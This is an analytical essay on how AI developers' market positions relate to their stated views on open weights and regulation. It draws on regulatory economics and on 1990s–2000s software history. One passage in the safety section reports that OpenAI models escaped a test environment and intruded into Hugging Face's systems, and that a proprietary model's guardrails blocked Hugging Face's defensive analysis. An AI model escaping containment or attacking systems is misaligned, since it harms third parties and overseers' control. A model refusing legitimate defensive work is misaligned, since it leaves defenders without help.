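# Market position as a predictor of AI developers' stated positions on openness and safety

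## The claim, and what "market position" and "openness" mean

AI developers often take public positions on two questions that directly affect their business: how much of a model its developer should release to outsiders, and what rules governments should place on models. Critics of the software industry have long suspected that companies choose such positions out of commercial interest, praising openness while they trail their competitors and warning of its dangers once they lead. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a well-known case.

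When OpenAI started in December 2015, it was a non-profit with nothing to sell. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever promised in its founding post (OpenAI, 2015) that the group would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. By March 2023, when it released GPT-4, OpenAI was a "capped-profit" company with heavy backing from Microsoft. It kept the model's architecture, hardware and training data secret, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told an interviewer that the early policy had been a mistake ("Flat out, we were wrong") and that open-sourcing very powerful AI made no sense. He also acknowledged that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", as quoted in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023).

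OpenAI's founders also worried about safety in 2015. They wrote that AI could damage society on a scale that was hard to imagine, and they wanted the technology spread as widely and evenly as possible. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) described the aim as preventing a takeover by an "AI superpower". OpenAI later reversed its position on spreading the technology while still citing safety. By then it had a product, a large investor and a lead over its rivals. The change could reflect a sincere response to stronger models or a company's wish to protect what it had gained.

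### Three versions of the claim

The claim that market position predicts what developers say can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may do little to support the others.

The weakest version of the claim is that, at any given date, companies in different market positions say different things. A snapshot is enough to test this. In July 2026, for instance, the chip maker Nvidia campaigned for an industry letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while Anthropic, which sells access to its own models, did not sign. But a snapshot could show this correlation even if nobody had changed their views to suit their business. People who distrust open release may found companies that sell access, and people who like it may build businesses that depend on it.

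A stronger version of the claim is that a single company's statements change when its own market position changes. Comparing a company with itself holds its founders and culture roughly constant. OpenAI's reversal fits this version. It released GPT-1 with its code and weights but kept the weights closed from GPT-3 onward, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. But the models became more powerful over the same years that the money at stake grew, so a developer who cared only about danger and one who cared only about revenue would both have stopped releasing weights at about the same time.

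The strictest version of the claim adds that a company's statements change soon after a commercial event, such as a product launch, a big investment or the loss of a lead. Timing helps separate the effect of these events from that of growing capabilities, because capabilities grow more or less gradually while the events happen on particular dates. OpenAI's two statements are nearly useless for this test because they are more than seven years apart. AI companies also have commercial events so often that almost any change of mind will fall near one, so the test is only convincing if the analyst decides beforehand which events count and how long a gap is too long.

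Even a perfect correlation between interest and statement would not show that a claim is false or that the speaker does not believe it.

### The parts of market position

"Market position" here means a company's competitive situation, and it has at least three parts that are worth keeping separate.

Capability rank is how a developer's best model compares with its rivals' best at a given date, and it can change quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because general benchmarks do not measure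 cyber capabilities alone. But a company's rank depends on the measure used, and a statement has to be compared with the developer's rank in the week it was made.

Revenue source is what the company sells. According to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, developers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through a hosted service, earn money mostly from subscriptions, customised versions and fees for each unit of text processed. A free download of comparable quality competes with all three. Meta has less to lose because it makes its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that releasing the company's Llama models did not undercut its revenue as it would for closed providers (cited in Fortune, 2025). Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips. Replit, whose product runs on other developers' models, benefits when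 those models get cheaper. Its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the "price pressure" from Chinese releases when he spoke to Forlini (2026) for *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

Relative compliance cost is what a rule would cost a company compared with what it would cost its rivals. Suppose a regulator required developers to repair any dangerous flaw in every running copy of a model. A company that hosts its own model can do this on its own servers, but a developer of open-weight models has no way to make users install the update, a limitation that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. For that developer, the rule would come close to a ban. Other rules would burden closed developers more. A duty to identify all training data would cost the Swiss developers of Apertus very little, since they already list every dataset they used (*Apertus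 1.5*, 2026). The same duty could force a closed developer to reveal trade secrets and possibly expose it to copyright lawsuits.

These parts can point to different positions, even for one company. OpenAI signed the industry letter even though in July 2026 it ranked near the top and sold access to closed models, both of which suggest little support for open weights. Forlini guesses that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models companies may offer. It had worked closely with officials before releasing its latest model in June, and the Trump administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market that month. On this reading, a ban on Chinese models would set a precedent that could seriously hurt OpenAI later, so expected compliance cost outweighed the other two parts.

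That story is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic, which had suffered the intervention that OpenAI supposedly feared, did not sign (though Amodei did come out against a ban). The two companies also talk very differently about risk in general. A Financial Times analysis, carried in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that about five in every 1,000 words published by Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Rank and revenue source can't easily explain that gap, because the two companies look much alike on both.

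The split also means that an analyst can nearly always find one of the three parts that fits a statement after the fact. For a fair test, the analyst has to specify in advance which part should dominate for which kind of question.

Leading the market may not make a company less open. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a strong form of the thesis, treating a developer's degree of openness as a profit-maximising response to its competitive position. But in its mathematical model, an established developer restricts openness only when its hold on business customers is moderate. When that hold is weak or very strong, opening up is more profitable. This result concerns what companies release, and their public statements could follow a different pattern.

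### Degrees of openness

"Open" covers a wide range of practices. At one end, users send prompts to a model on someone else's servers and get answers back. Further along, they can download the model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses "open-weight" only for models whose developers provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. At the far end, outsiders also get the training data and training code. The examples in the first four rows below come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

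| Degree of openness | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers to prompts, through an app or a programming interface | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Hosted access with fine-tuning | The option to adapt the model to their own needs through the developer's service | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | A copy of the model to run and modify on their own computers | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
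| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | All the main components, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM |
| Weights, data and code, fully open | All the main components, for any use | Apertus 1.5, with small reservations |

The Apertus developers release the weights and code under a standard open source licence, but they gate the download and publish an acceptable-use policy, the two reservations noted in the last row.

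Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. In software, the term means source code that anyone may use, study, change and share. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, has written one for AI that keeps those four freedoms and requires developers to supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require developers to supply all of the data itself, and people still argue about that. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) puts systems with full training data in a separate, higher category. Careful writers also disagree about how to classify particular models. That paper classifies OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 as "partially open", while the *International AI Safety Report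 2026* counts them as open-weight.

Licences also affect how open a model is. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, notes that Meta let companies use Llama for free only if they had fewer than 700 million users, and barred them from training other language models on its outputs. Terms like these do not meet the requirement that people be free to use a model for any purpose without permission. Executives nevertheless tend to say "open source" when they mean open weights. Zuckerberg did so in an August 2026 essay, reported by Fortune (2026), in which he again championed open release after being more cautious in 2025.

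Openness also depends on which model a company opens. Foster's survey of releases up to August 2025 shows that Google and OpenAI openly released lightweight versions of their main models, and Elon Musk's xAI openly released an old one, while the leading versions stayed closed. An executive who declares support for open models may well be sincere, but may mean only models that are weaker than each company's best.

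### The safety arguments on each side

The argument against releasing the weights of powerful models is that developers lose control of them. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

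The case for release rests on distrust of the few companies that would otherwise hold the technology. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Microsoft posted, argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them concentrates power and creates single points of failure. With open weights, many independent researchers can look for flaws and work on safeguards.

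Both camps concede a good deal. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. They disagree mainly about whether broad access to strong models helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it does, at least in cybersecurity. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and worries most about biology, where an attacker with a capable model might weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to roll out.

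One incident from that month supports the signatories' case. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a proprietary model, but the model's safety guardrails blocked the work, so the company switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. The open model helped a defender, but a single case in cybersecurity is weak evidence about biology. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a poll in which AI experts split over whether to ban future open models that could help create weapons of mass destruction. With experts divided, a company can find a respectable argument for whichever side suits it.

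### Stated positions, conduct and lobbying

A stated position is what a company says in public, such as in essays, testimony, open letters and formal comments to regulators. It is distinct from conduct, which is what the company releases, and from lobbying, which is what it asks of officials in private. All three may serve the same interest, but they can differ, and a company gives up much less by signing a letter than by giving away a model. Google and OpenAI both signed a letter supporting open-weight AI in July 2026 while offering mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, but the letter doesn't commit any of them to releasing anything.

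Lobbying is harder to observe, and outsiders usually learn of it from reporters. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies warning policymakers in Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were not an argument against openness. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), both companies have also lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The letter defends distillation as a legitimate technique but makes an exception for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", so OpenAI could sign it without formally contradicting its lobbying.

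Political donations are even harder to interpret. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump, and Forlini mentions the gift alongside his remarks in favour of access to many models. The gift may have helped him get a hearing, but it doesn't show what he would ask for on open weights, so it should not be coded as a position on them.

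## What economics predicts a company will say, from the 1970s to 2026

Economists have studied the political interests of companies for more than fifty years, at first in industries such as oil, trucking and banking. Their theories concern what a company stands to gain from a rule, or from a product that somebody else gives away. Predicting what the company will say in public also requires assuming that companies mostly argue for what profits them, and keep quiet when the argument would embarrass them. That assumption is plausible for a trade association, but less obviously true of a company whose founders hold strong views.

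### Industries that ask for regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry with political influence will try to use the government's power to compel people, which companies lack. Most economists at the time thought instead that governments regulated industries to protect the public.

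Stigler listed four things that industries ask governments for: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or help complements, and fixed prices. A cash subsidy attracts new companies that claim a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the benefit with the companies already there. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to a subsidy that they would have had to share with every new refinery. He thought the quotas cost the public at least $5 billion a year.

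Stigler's main test concerned limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so they had an interest in strict limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, he found looser limits where the average rail journey was long, since trucks were little threat to the railways there. Limits were also looser where farms had more trucks and where more of the highways had a high-quality surface. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

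A state with poor roads has good reason to keep heavy trucks off them, so the railways were sometimes asking for a weight limit that the public needed anyway. Stigler's figures fit a mixture of private and public motives at least as well as they fit his slogan.

Others later called the general idea "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated companies, or some of them, instead of the public. Stigler didn't use the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket identifies the "as a rule" sentence as the chief example of his overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which rules that do some good for health or safety can still burden small companies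 more than large ones. Large drug makers can afford the trials that the US Food and Drug Administration demands far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market. This version is more useful for AI because it allows for a company to gain from a rule that is also worth having.

Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so rules often favour them over large ones. Under the oil quotas of 1959 the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. A big AI developer that asks for regulation may therefore get a law that exempts its smaller rivals.

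### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler wrote mostly about whole industries, but *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explained how one company can profit at the expense of others in the same industry. The traditional way to hurt a rival is a price war, but a large company loses more money in one than a small company does, because it sells more units at the low price. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival survives. Salop and Scheffman's examples include exclusive contracts, advertising races and government regulation. They observe that a mandatory product standard can shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

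In their model a dominant firm competes with many small ones. When a small firm's marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) rises, it supplies less, and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. If the rule leaves demand unchanged, the price rise is:

price rise = increase in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + D ÷ ((1 − s) × S))

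Here s is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, D is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases, and S is the percentage by which the small firms expand their supply. Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, D is 1 and S is 2. A rule that adds $9 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $4. The dominant firm gains even if the rule adds $3 to its own average cost. A company can therefore complain truthfully that a rule is expensive for it and still profit from the rule.

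Many of the costs of AI regulation, such as tests, reports and lawyers, would be much the same however many customers a developer has. If they came to $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% for an entrant with $20 million.

This fixed cost works differently from the $9 in the example above. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so an entrant that stays in business has no new reason to raise its prices. The established company gains only if the entrant gives up or never starts. Exempting companies with less than, say, $100 million in revenue would remove the advantage over this entrant, so a company's view of such exemptions is worth knowing.

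A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model from use would cost a seller of closed models almost nothing but rule out open weights altogether, as would a duty to repair every running copy. An exemption for small companies would not help a rich open-weight developer. Such a rule is close to the product standard that Salop and Scheffman had in mind, although the safety case for it may be excellent.

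Spending on safety can also give a company a commercial advantage later. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, count safety and governance expertise among the assets that could protect established AI developers from newcomers, along with computing power and training data. A company that has already built and demonstrated its safety systems may meet a regulator's demands more efficiently and be more credible when it says it has met them. So a developer that invests in safety out of real concern could end up with a financial reason to want everyone held to its standard.

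### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described such coalitions in a 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*. His example was laws in the American South that banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had an incentive to help quietly.

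A rule on withdrawing models could easily attract supporters with and without a financial interest in it. A biosecurity researcher might back it for fear of engineered viruses, and a seller of closed models might back it to get rid of free competitors. A law protecting the right to publish weights would likewise draw support from academics who need to inspect models and from companies that sell the chips to run them.

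In AI the Baptist and the bootlegger are often the same person. A founder can sincerely fear misuse and also own a large stake in a company that would gain from restrictions. Another may sincerely distrust concentrated power and also sell a product that needs cheap models. Either founder would make the moral argument in public whatever the real motive, so the argument alone is weak evidence of that motive.

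The details of a proposal reveal more about its supporters' motives. A bootlegger benefits from a ban on Sunday liquor sales but would lose his best day's business under a ban on Sunday drinking. Someone who worries only about the misuse of AI should want checks on closed models as well as open ones, since thieves can steal closed models' weights and customers can abuse their services. A company that mainly wants to protect its revenue would prefer a rule that burdens only its rivals' products.

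### Making a complement cheap

Stigler illustrated the third item on his list with butter producers, who want to suppress margarine and encourage the baking of bread. Margarine is a substitute for butter, while bread is a complement, a product that makes butter more valuable when people use the two together. Similarly, a free open-weight model is a substitute for what a company sells if it sells access to its own model, but a complement if the company's product runs on models.

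The programmer Joel Spolsky made this into a general rule for the software business in a 2002 essay, "Strategy Letter V". Demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper, so clever companies try to turn their complements into commodities, which many suppliers sell at close to cost.

Suppose buyers will pay $100 in total for an application and the model it needs. If the model costs $40, the application seller can charge at most $60. If the model's price drops to $5, the application seller can charge up to $95. Buyers still pay $100 for the same thing, but $35 of it has moved from the model's developer to the application seller. With three million customers, that would be worth up to $105 million to the application seller, enough to justify spending a good deal on a free model that earned nothing itself. The gain would be smaller if several companies sold similar applications, because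 competition would pass much of the $35 on to buyers.

Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in "Some Simple Economics of Open Source", also from 2002, that a company should open its own code if the extra profit on complements exceeds the profit it gives up on the code. They expected the temptation to be strongest for companies too small to compete in the market for the code itself, or so far behind the leader that they were about to drop out. Such companies have little profit to give up, so on this account a laggard's enthusiasm for openness can be explained without assuming hypocrisy.

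The complement can also be a service. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, describe a theoretical paper by Leisten (2025) in which a developer does best by giving its model away if hosting or business partnerships are profitable enough. Alibaba does something like this. Xu and colleagues note that it releases the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open AI might be a single "rogue" technology giant that used openness to compete against the others. They had Meta in mind, but doubted that its approach would survive competitive pressure.

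### Models written for AI

Economists have since built these ideas into mathematical models of AI developers. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) supports the simple rule that leading developers keep their models closed. Among 86 language models, developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a model for every ten points by which it beat the best existing open model on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test scored out of 100. After Habibi accounted for this lead, a model's absolute score made almost no difference.

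That result helps separate two explanations that are hard to tell apart in OpenAI's history, because the danger and the money grew over the same years. If developers closed their models simply because the models were becoming more capable, the absolute score should have mattered. The evidence is weak, however, because the sample is small, MMLU is a poor measure of danger, and the figures cover what companies released, not what they said.

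Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers with a similar lead. Habibi's theory explains this by the number of applications a company owns. Outside developers improve an open model, and a company with many applications can use the improved version in all of them. A company with few applications gains little from that and needs the licence fees. But a company that owned most of the world's applications would do most of the improving itself and would need outsiders less. Companies with a middling share of all the applications that could use the model are therefore the most willing to open it. Even the technology giants may have only a middling share, because language models have so many uses.

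Habibi then asks what a company would do if it could make the open-source community more or less productive, for instance by investing in it or by lobbying. The company would help the community if its lead over the best open model were small or moderate, and try to hold it back if the lead were large. Of all the results here, this comes closest to a prediction about public statements. It also implies that a single company's position should change over time as it pulls ahead or falls back.

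Jamison and Yu studied what companies gain from opening their models, using 95 open-weight models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI released between July 2023 and October 2025. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to long-term gains, in which outside developers' work improves the company's next model and the better model attracts more developers. They could not observe the costs directly, so they inferred them from the companies' choices by assuming that those choices maximised profit. Their estimate therefore can't be used to show that profit was the motive.

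The November 2026 version of Xu and colleagues' paper complicates the simple rule by offering a possible reason why a strong leader might open up. Its economic model has three players and two periods. In the first period, an incumbent developer offers the only AI model and chooses a high or low licence fee and a degree of openness. A deployer, such as the maker of a coding tool, adapts the AI model for its users. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival AI model at the low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

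Openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. But the tools and information the incumbent publishes also make the entrant's model easier to adapt later. Experience favors the incumbent, because the deployer learns the model's quirks as it uses it, and in the basic version of the theory none of this knowledge carries over to a rival. The deployer stays with the incumbent if the benefit of its experience is at least as large as the help that the incumbent's openness gives the entrant.

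The incumbent then has three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens fully and loses the deployer. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use that the deployer stays even if the incumbent is fairly open. The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to the values from one of their illustrations, with profits in arbitrary units.

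| Strength of model-specific learning | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Best strategy | Openness, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | Harvest | 100% |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | Defend | 22% |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | Dominate | 86% |

When experience matters little, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much, so it stays open and takes what profit it can now. When experience matters more, keeping the deployer is worthwhile, but only if the incumbent withholds things that would help the entrant. When experience matters a great deal, the deployer is so attached to the model that the incumbent can be open again without losing it. The incumbent leads the market in all three cases but becomes less open only in the second.

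This contradicts the rule that market leaders close their models, but only under certain conditions. At other parameter values, some of the three regions can disappear. If the deployer's experience is also useful with rival models, Dominate may never be worthwhile. Xu and colleagues also assume that the rival models are about equally capable, whereas Habibi's result depends on a lead in quality. Their "openness" covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights, so an incumbent could be quite open in their sense while keeping its weights secret. Habibi's theory is therefore a more direct guide for predicting positions on open weights.

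Xu and colleagues' theory implies that a law requiring full openness would change nothing for a Harvest company, but would make a Defend or Dominate company lose its customer. A company that is already fairly open may therefore oppose a requirement to be completely open. It would have a reasonable argument, because under Dominate such a law can lead the incumbent to raise its fee, and users can end up worse off.

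Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, model who gains when a regulator defines "open source" and penalises models that fall short. A "generalist" develops the model and a "specialist" adapts it. Opening the model costs the generalist its licence revenue. It loses more when the model is strong or the definition strict, so a larger penalty is needed to persuade it to open. If the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can make both companies better off, because the specialist improves the model and there is more revenue to share. If the model is stronger, the rule can move revenue from the generalist to the specialist. If the penalty is too small relative to the strictness of the definition, the generalist pays it and stays closed, and both companies lose. We would therefore expect specialists to favour openness rules in general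 but worry about badly designed ones. The theory leaves out the safety risks of open models, so it describes the companies' interests but doesn't show whether a rule is wise.

### The predictions

The table below gives priority to one part of market position for each question, so that the predictions are fixed in advance. For open weights, that part is the source of a company's revenue, and capability rank matters only for companies that sell access to models. For regulation, it is relative compliance cost. Many companies belong to more than one type (Google sells advertising, cloud hosting and access to models), so the analyst should classify each by its largest source of revenue before reading its statements.

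The trailing seller of access is the hardest to predict. It loses little by releasing its own weights, but it has few applications that would benefit from the improvements, and other companies' free models undercut both it and the leader. The chip seller gains from open weights if they lead more people to run models, but it would have less reason to campaign for them if a few closed developers bought most of its chips.

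| Type of company | Predicted position on open weights | Predicted position on regulation | A statement that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading seller of access | Warns against releasing the strongest models and accepts the release of weaker ones | Supports duties to test, report and be able to withdraw models; opposes compulsory openness | A call to protect the release of models as strong as its own |
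| Trailing seller of access | Favours open weights, less so as it catches up | Opposes fixed costs unless small companies are exempt; accepts duties that apply only to the leaders | A call to restrict open weights while it is still well behind |
| Seller of a product that uses models | Favours open weights | Supports openness duties for model developers; opposes bans on models and duties on products | Support for a ban on strong open models |
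| Chip seller | Favours open weights | Opposes limits on training, releasing models or selling chips; cares little about disclosure | Support for limits on training |
| Start-up building on others' models | Strongly favours open weights | Similar to the product seller, but also wants exemptions for small companies | Support for a costly duty that applies to companies of every size |

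## Browsers and operating systems: Netscape, Microsoft and IBM, 1995 to 2020

Software companies argued about openness long before AI developers did, and enough time has passed to check some of their claims. Netscape, Microsoft and IBM competed in overlapping markets in the late 1990s and took very different positions. A confidential Microsoft memo also leaked, so outsiders can compare the company's public statements with what its staff wrote in private.

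### Netscape opens its browser

Netscape's Navigator was the leading web browser of the mid-1990s. In October 1994 the company announced that Navigator would be free for non-commercial use, but when it released the finished version two months later, it promised free copies only to schools and non-profit organisations. It asked other users to pay roughly $40 to $50, though many never did, and kept the source code secret.

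By January 1998 Netscape's share of the browser market had shrunk to around 60%, according to CNNfn's *Netscape frees up browser* (1998). Microsoft, which gave Internet Explorer away, had about 40%, according to Lash and Macavinta's *Netscape Communicator to become freeware* (1998). Netscape expected a loss for the last quarter of 1997 and was cutting about 400 jobs. On 22 January it made its standard browser free and promised to publish the source code of the next version.

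In Netscape's press release (Netscape, 1998), its chief executive, Jim Barksdale, said that publishing the code would "ignite the creative energies of the entire Net community", and the company planned to put the best outside improvements into its own releases. Netscape also said openly that a free browser would bring customers to its server software and website. Stand-alone browser sales had dropped from about 45% of revenue to 13% in a year, which Netscape described as a successful shift towards other business. Netscape did not mention Microsoft or the job cuts in the release.

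Netscape looks like the laggard of economic theory, with little profit left to lose on its code and something to gain on complementary products. Even so, Kathryn Hale, an analyst at the research firm Dataquest, told CNNfn that the price cuts were a "huge revenue hit", since even the corporate version went from $79 to $29. She also thought that publishing the code was the one move Microsoft could never copy, although Microsoft could always match a price of zero.

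The timing of the release fits the commercial explanation well, but it also fits another. In May 1997 the programmer Eric Raymond had published *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay arguing that a crowd of outside programmers can find and fix bugs faster than a closed team. Netscape's chief technology officer, Eric Hahn, cited the essay as a reason for the release. Netscape would have done the same thing at about the same time whether Raymond had persuaded it or it was running out of money.

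### Microsoft from 1995 to 2001

Microsoft entered the browser market late, in August 1995, and was soon giving Internet Explorer away, though it did not publish the code. It could afford this because it made its money from Windows and Office, and it had good reason to worry about browsers. Developers wrote programs for Windows because most people had it, and people bought Windows because most programs ran on it. A browser that could run programs on any operating system might eventually have broken that cycle. Judge Kollar-Kotelly's (2002) opinion in the later antitrust case, *New York v. Microsoft Corp.*, explains this theory.

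Microsoft was behind in browsers but dominant in operating systems, and giving away its browser helped protect Windows. An appeals court did not object to Microsoft offering the browser free to internet providers, but it condemned the accompanying exclusive contracts. Some providers had agreed to keep Navigator below a fixed share, typically 25%, of the internet software they shipped.

By 1998 Microsoft was competing with free, open products. That August one of its engineers, Vinod Valloppillil, wrote a confidential memo about open source, which Raymond obtained in late October and published with his own comments. Valloppillil (1998), in *Halloween Document I*, called open source a "direct, short-term revenue and platform threat", especially to Windows NT, Microsoft's system for servers. Linux, a free operating system, and Apache, a free web server, had spread partly because they relied on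 simple protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data. Valloppillil proposed that Microsoft extend these protocols and develop new ones, and so "deny OSS [open-source software] projects entry into the market". Programs that followed only the public standard would then work less well with Microsoft's products. Microsoft confirmed that the memo was genuine but said it was an engineering study, not official policy.

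Microsoft campaigned publicly against open source in 2001. In February Jim Allchin, who ran the Windows business, told Bloomberg that he worried about governments encouraging open source and that policymakers did not understand the threat. In May Craig Mundie, a senior vice president, spoke at New York University against the General Public License, which covers Linux and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes on the same terms. Mundie said that this endangered companies' intellectual property and that open-source development carried inherent security risks. In June Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, told the Chicago Sun-Times that Linux was "a cancer" that attached itself to the intellectual property of everything it touched.

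Mundie's criticism of the licence had some basis, because a company that mixes code under it into a product it sells may have to publish code it would rather keep private. But a business that only runs Linux on its servers has no such duty. Ballmer's remark gave those businesses, which were the customers Microsoft stood to lose, the false impression that they were at risk.

### IBM and Linux

In December 2000 IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, announced that the company would invest $1 billion in Linux during 2001. IBM sold servers, consulting and business software such as databases, all of which became more attractive if the operating system underneath was free. Linux also weakened Microsoft and Sun Microsystems, which sold competing operating systems. In early 2002 IBM executives said they had already recovered nearly all of the money. The $1 billion was IBM's own figure, and it probably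 included a good deal of routine work to make existing products run on Linux.

Valloppillil had noticed the same strategy in 1998, when IBM began to support Apache. He wrote that IBM was treating the web server as a commodity in the hope of making its money on the more complicated application software it sold alongside. He found a simpler example in Cobalt, a small hardware maker that aimed to sell a Linux server for around $1,000, when a licence for Windows NT Server alone retailed at $800. Paying programmers to improve Linux was cheaper for Cobalt than paying Microsoft for every machine.

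IBM was enthusiastic about Linux but kept its own most profitable code closed, including its mainframe operating system and its main database. In 1983, when it dominated the mainframe business, it had announced that it would stop supplying source code with new mainframe software, although customers were used to modifying it. IBM's decisions are easy to predict from what it was selling, though its general opinion of openness is hard to make out from this record. Capability rank predicts those decisions less well, since IBM still led in mainframes when it embraced Linux.

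### The national-security argument of 2002

The Microsoft antitrust case provides the closest precedent for today's arguments about open weights. In November 2001 Microsoft agreed with the US Department of Justice to disclose some of its protocols and APIs (the interfaces other programs use to call on Windows), but it could withhold anything whose disclosure would compromise security. Nine states and the District of Columbia rejected the settlement and asked for much wider disclosure, including a secure site where outside developers could inspect Windows source code.

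Microsoft's executives testified against this in the spring of 2002, Bill Gates in April and Allchin in May. *Gates Paints Doomsday Scenario* (Carlson, 2002) reports Gates's warning that the company might have to show code to people whom US law barred from seeing it.

Allchin said that the states' proposal would greatly increase the risk of data theft and of attacks on computers. The more virus writers knew about the anti-virus mechanisms in Windows, for instance, the more easily he thought they could disable them. He added that "[i]t is no exaggeration to say that the national security is also implicated" by hackers' efforts to break into networks, noting that computers running Windows were in use throughout the Department of Defense and by American forces in Afghanistan. Carlson (2002), in *Allchin*, summarized his claim as a warning that sharing information with competitors could damage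 national security and even threaten the war effort.

Under cross-examination, Allchin narrowed the claim considerably. Kevin Hodges, a lawyer for the states, asked which protocols Microsoft would actually withhold. Allchin thought it might be only one, part of the Message Queuing feature. The protocol contained a mistake, and disclosing it would expose the companies that used the protocol. A Microsoft spokesman confirmed to Computerworld that the flaw existed and that the company had not yet distributed a fix. Allchin, who had not finished his list, also wanted to withhold at least two APIs for protecting Windows system files, and some that dealt with piracy and digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops people copying music and films.

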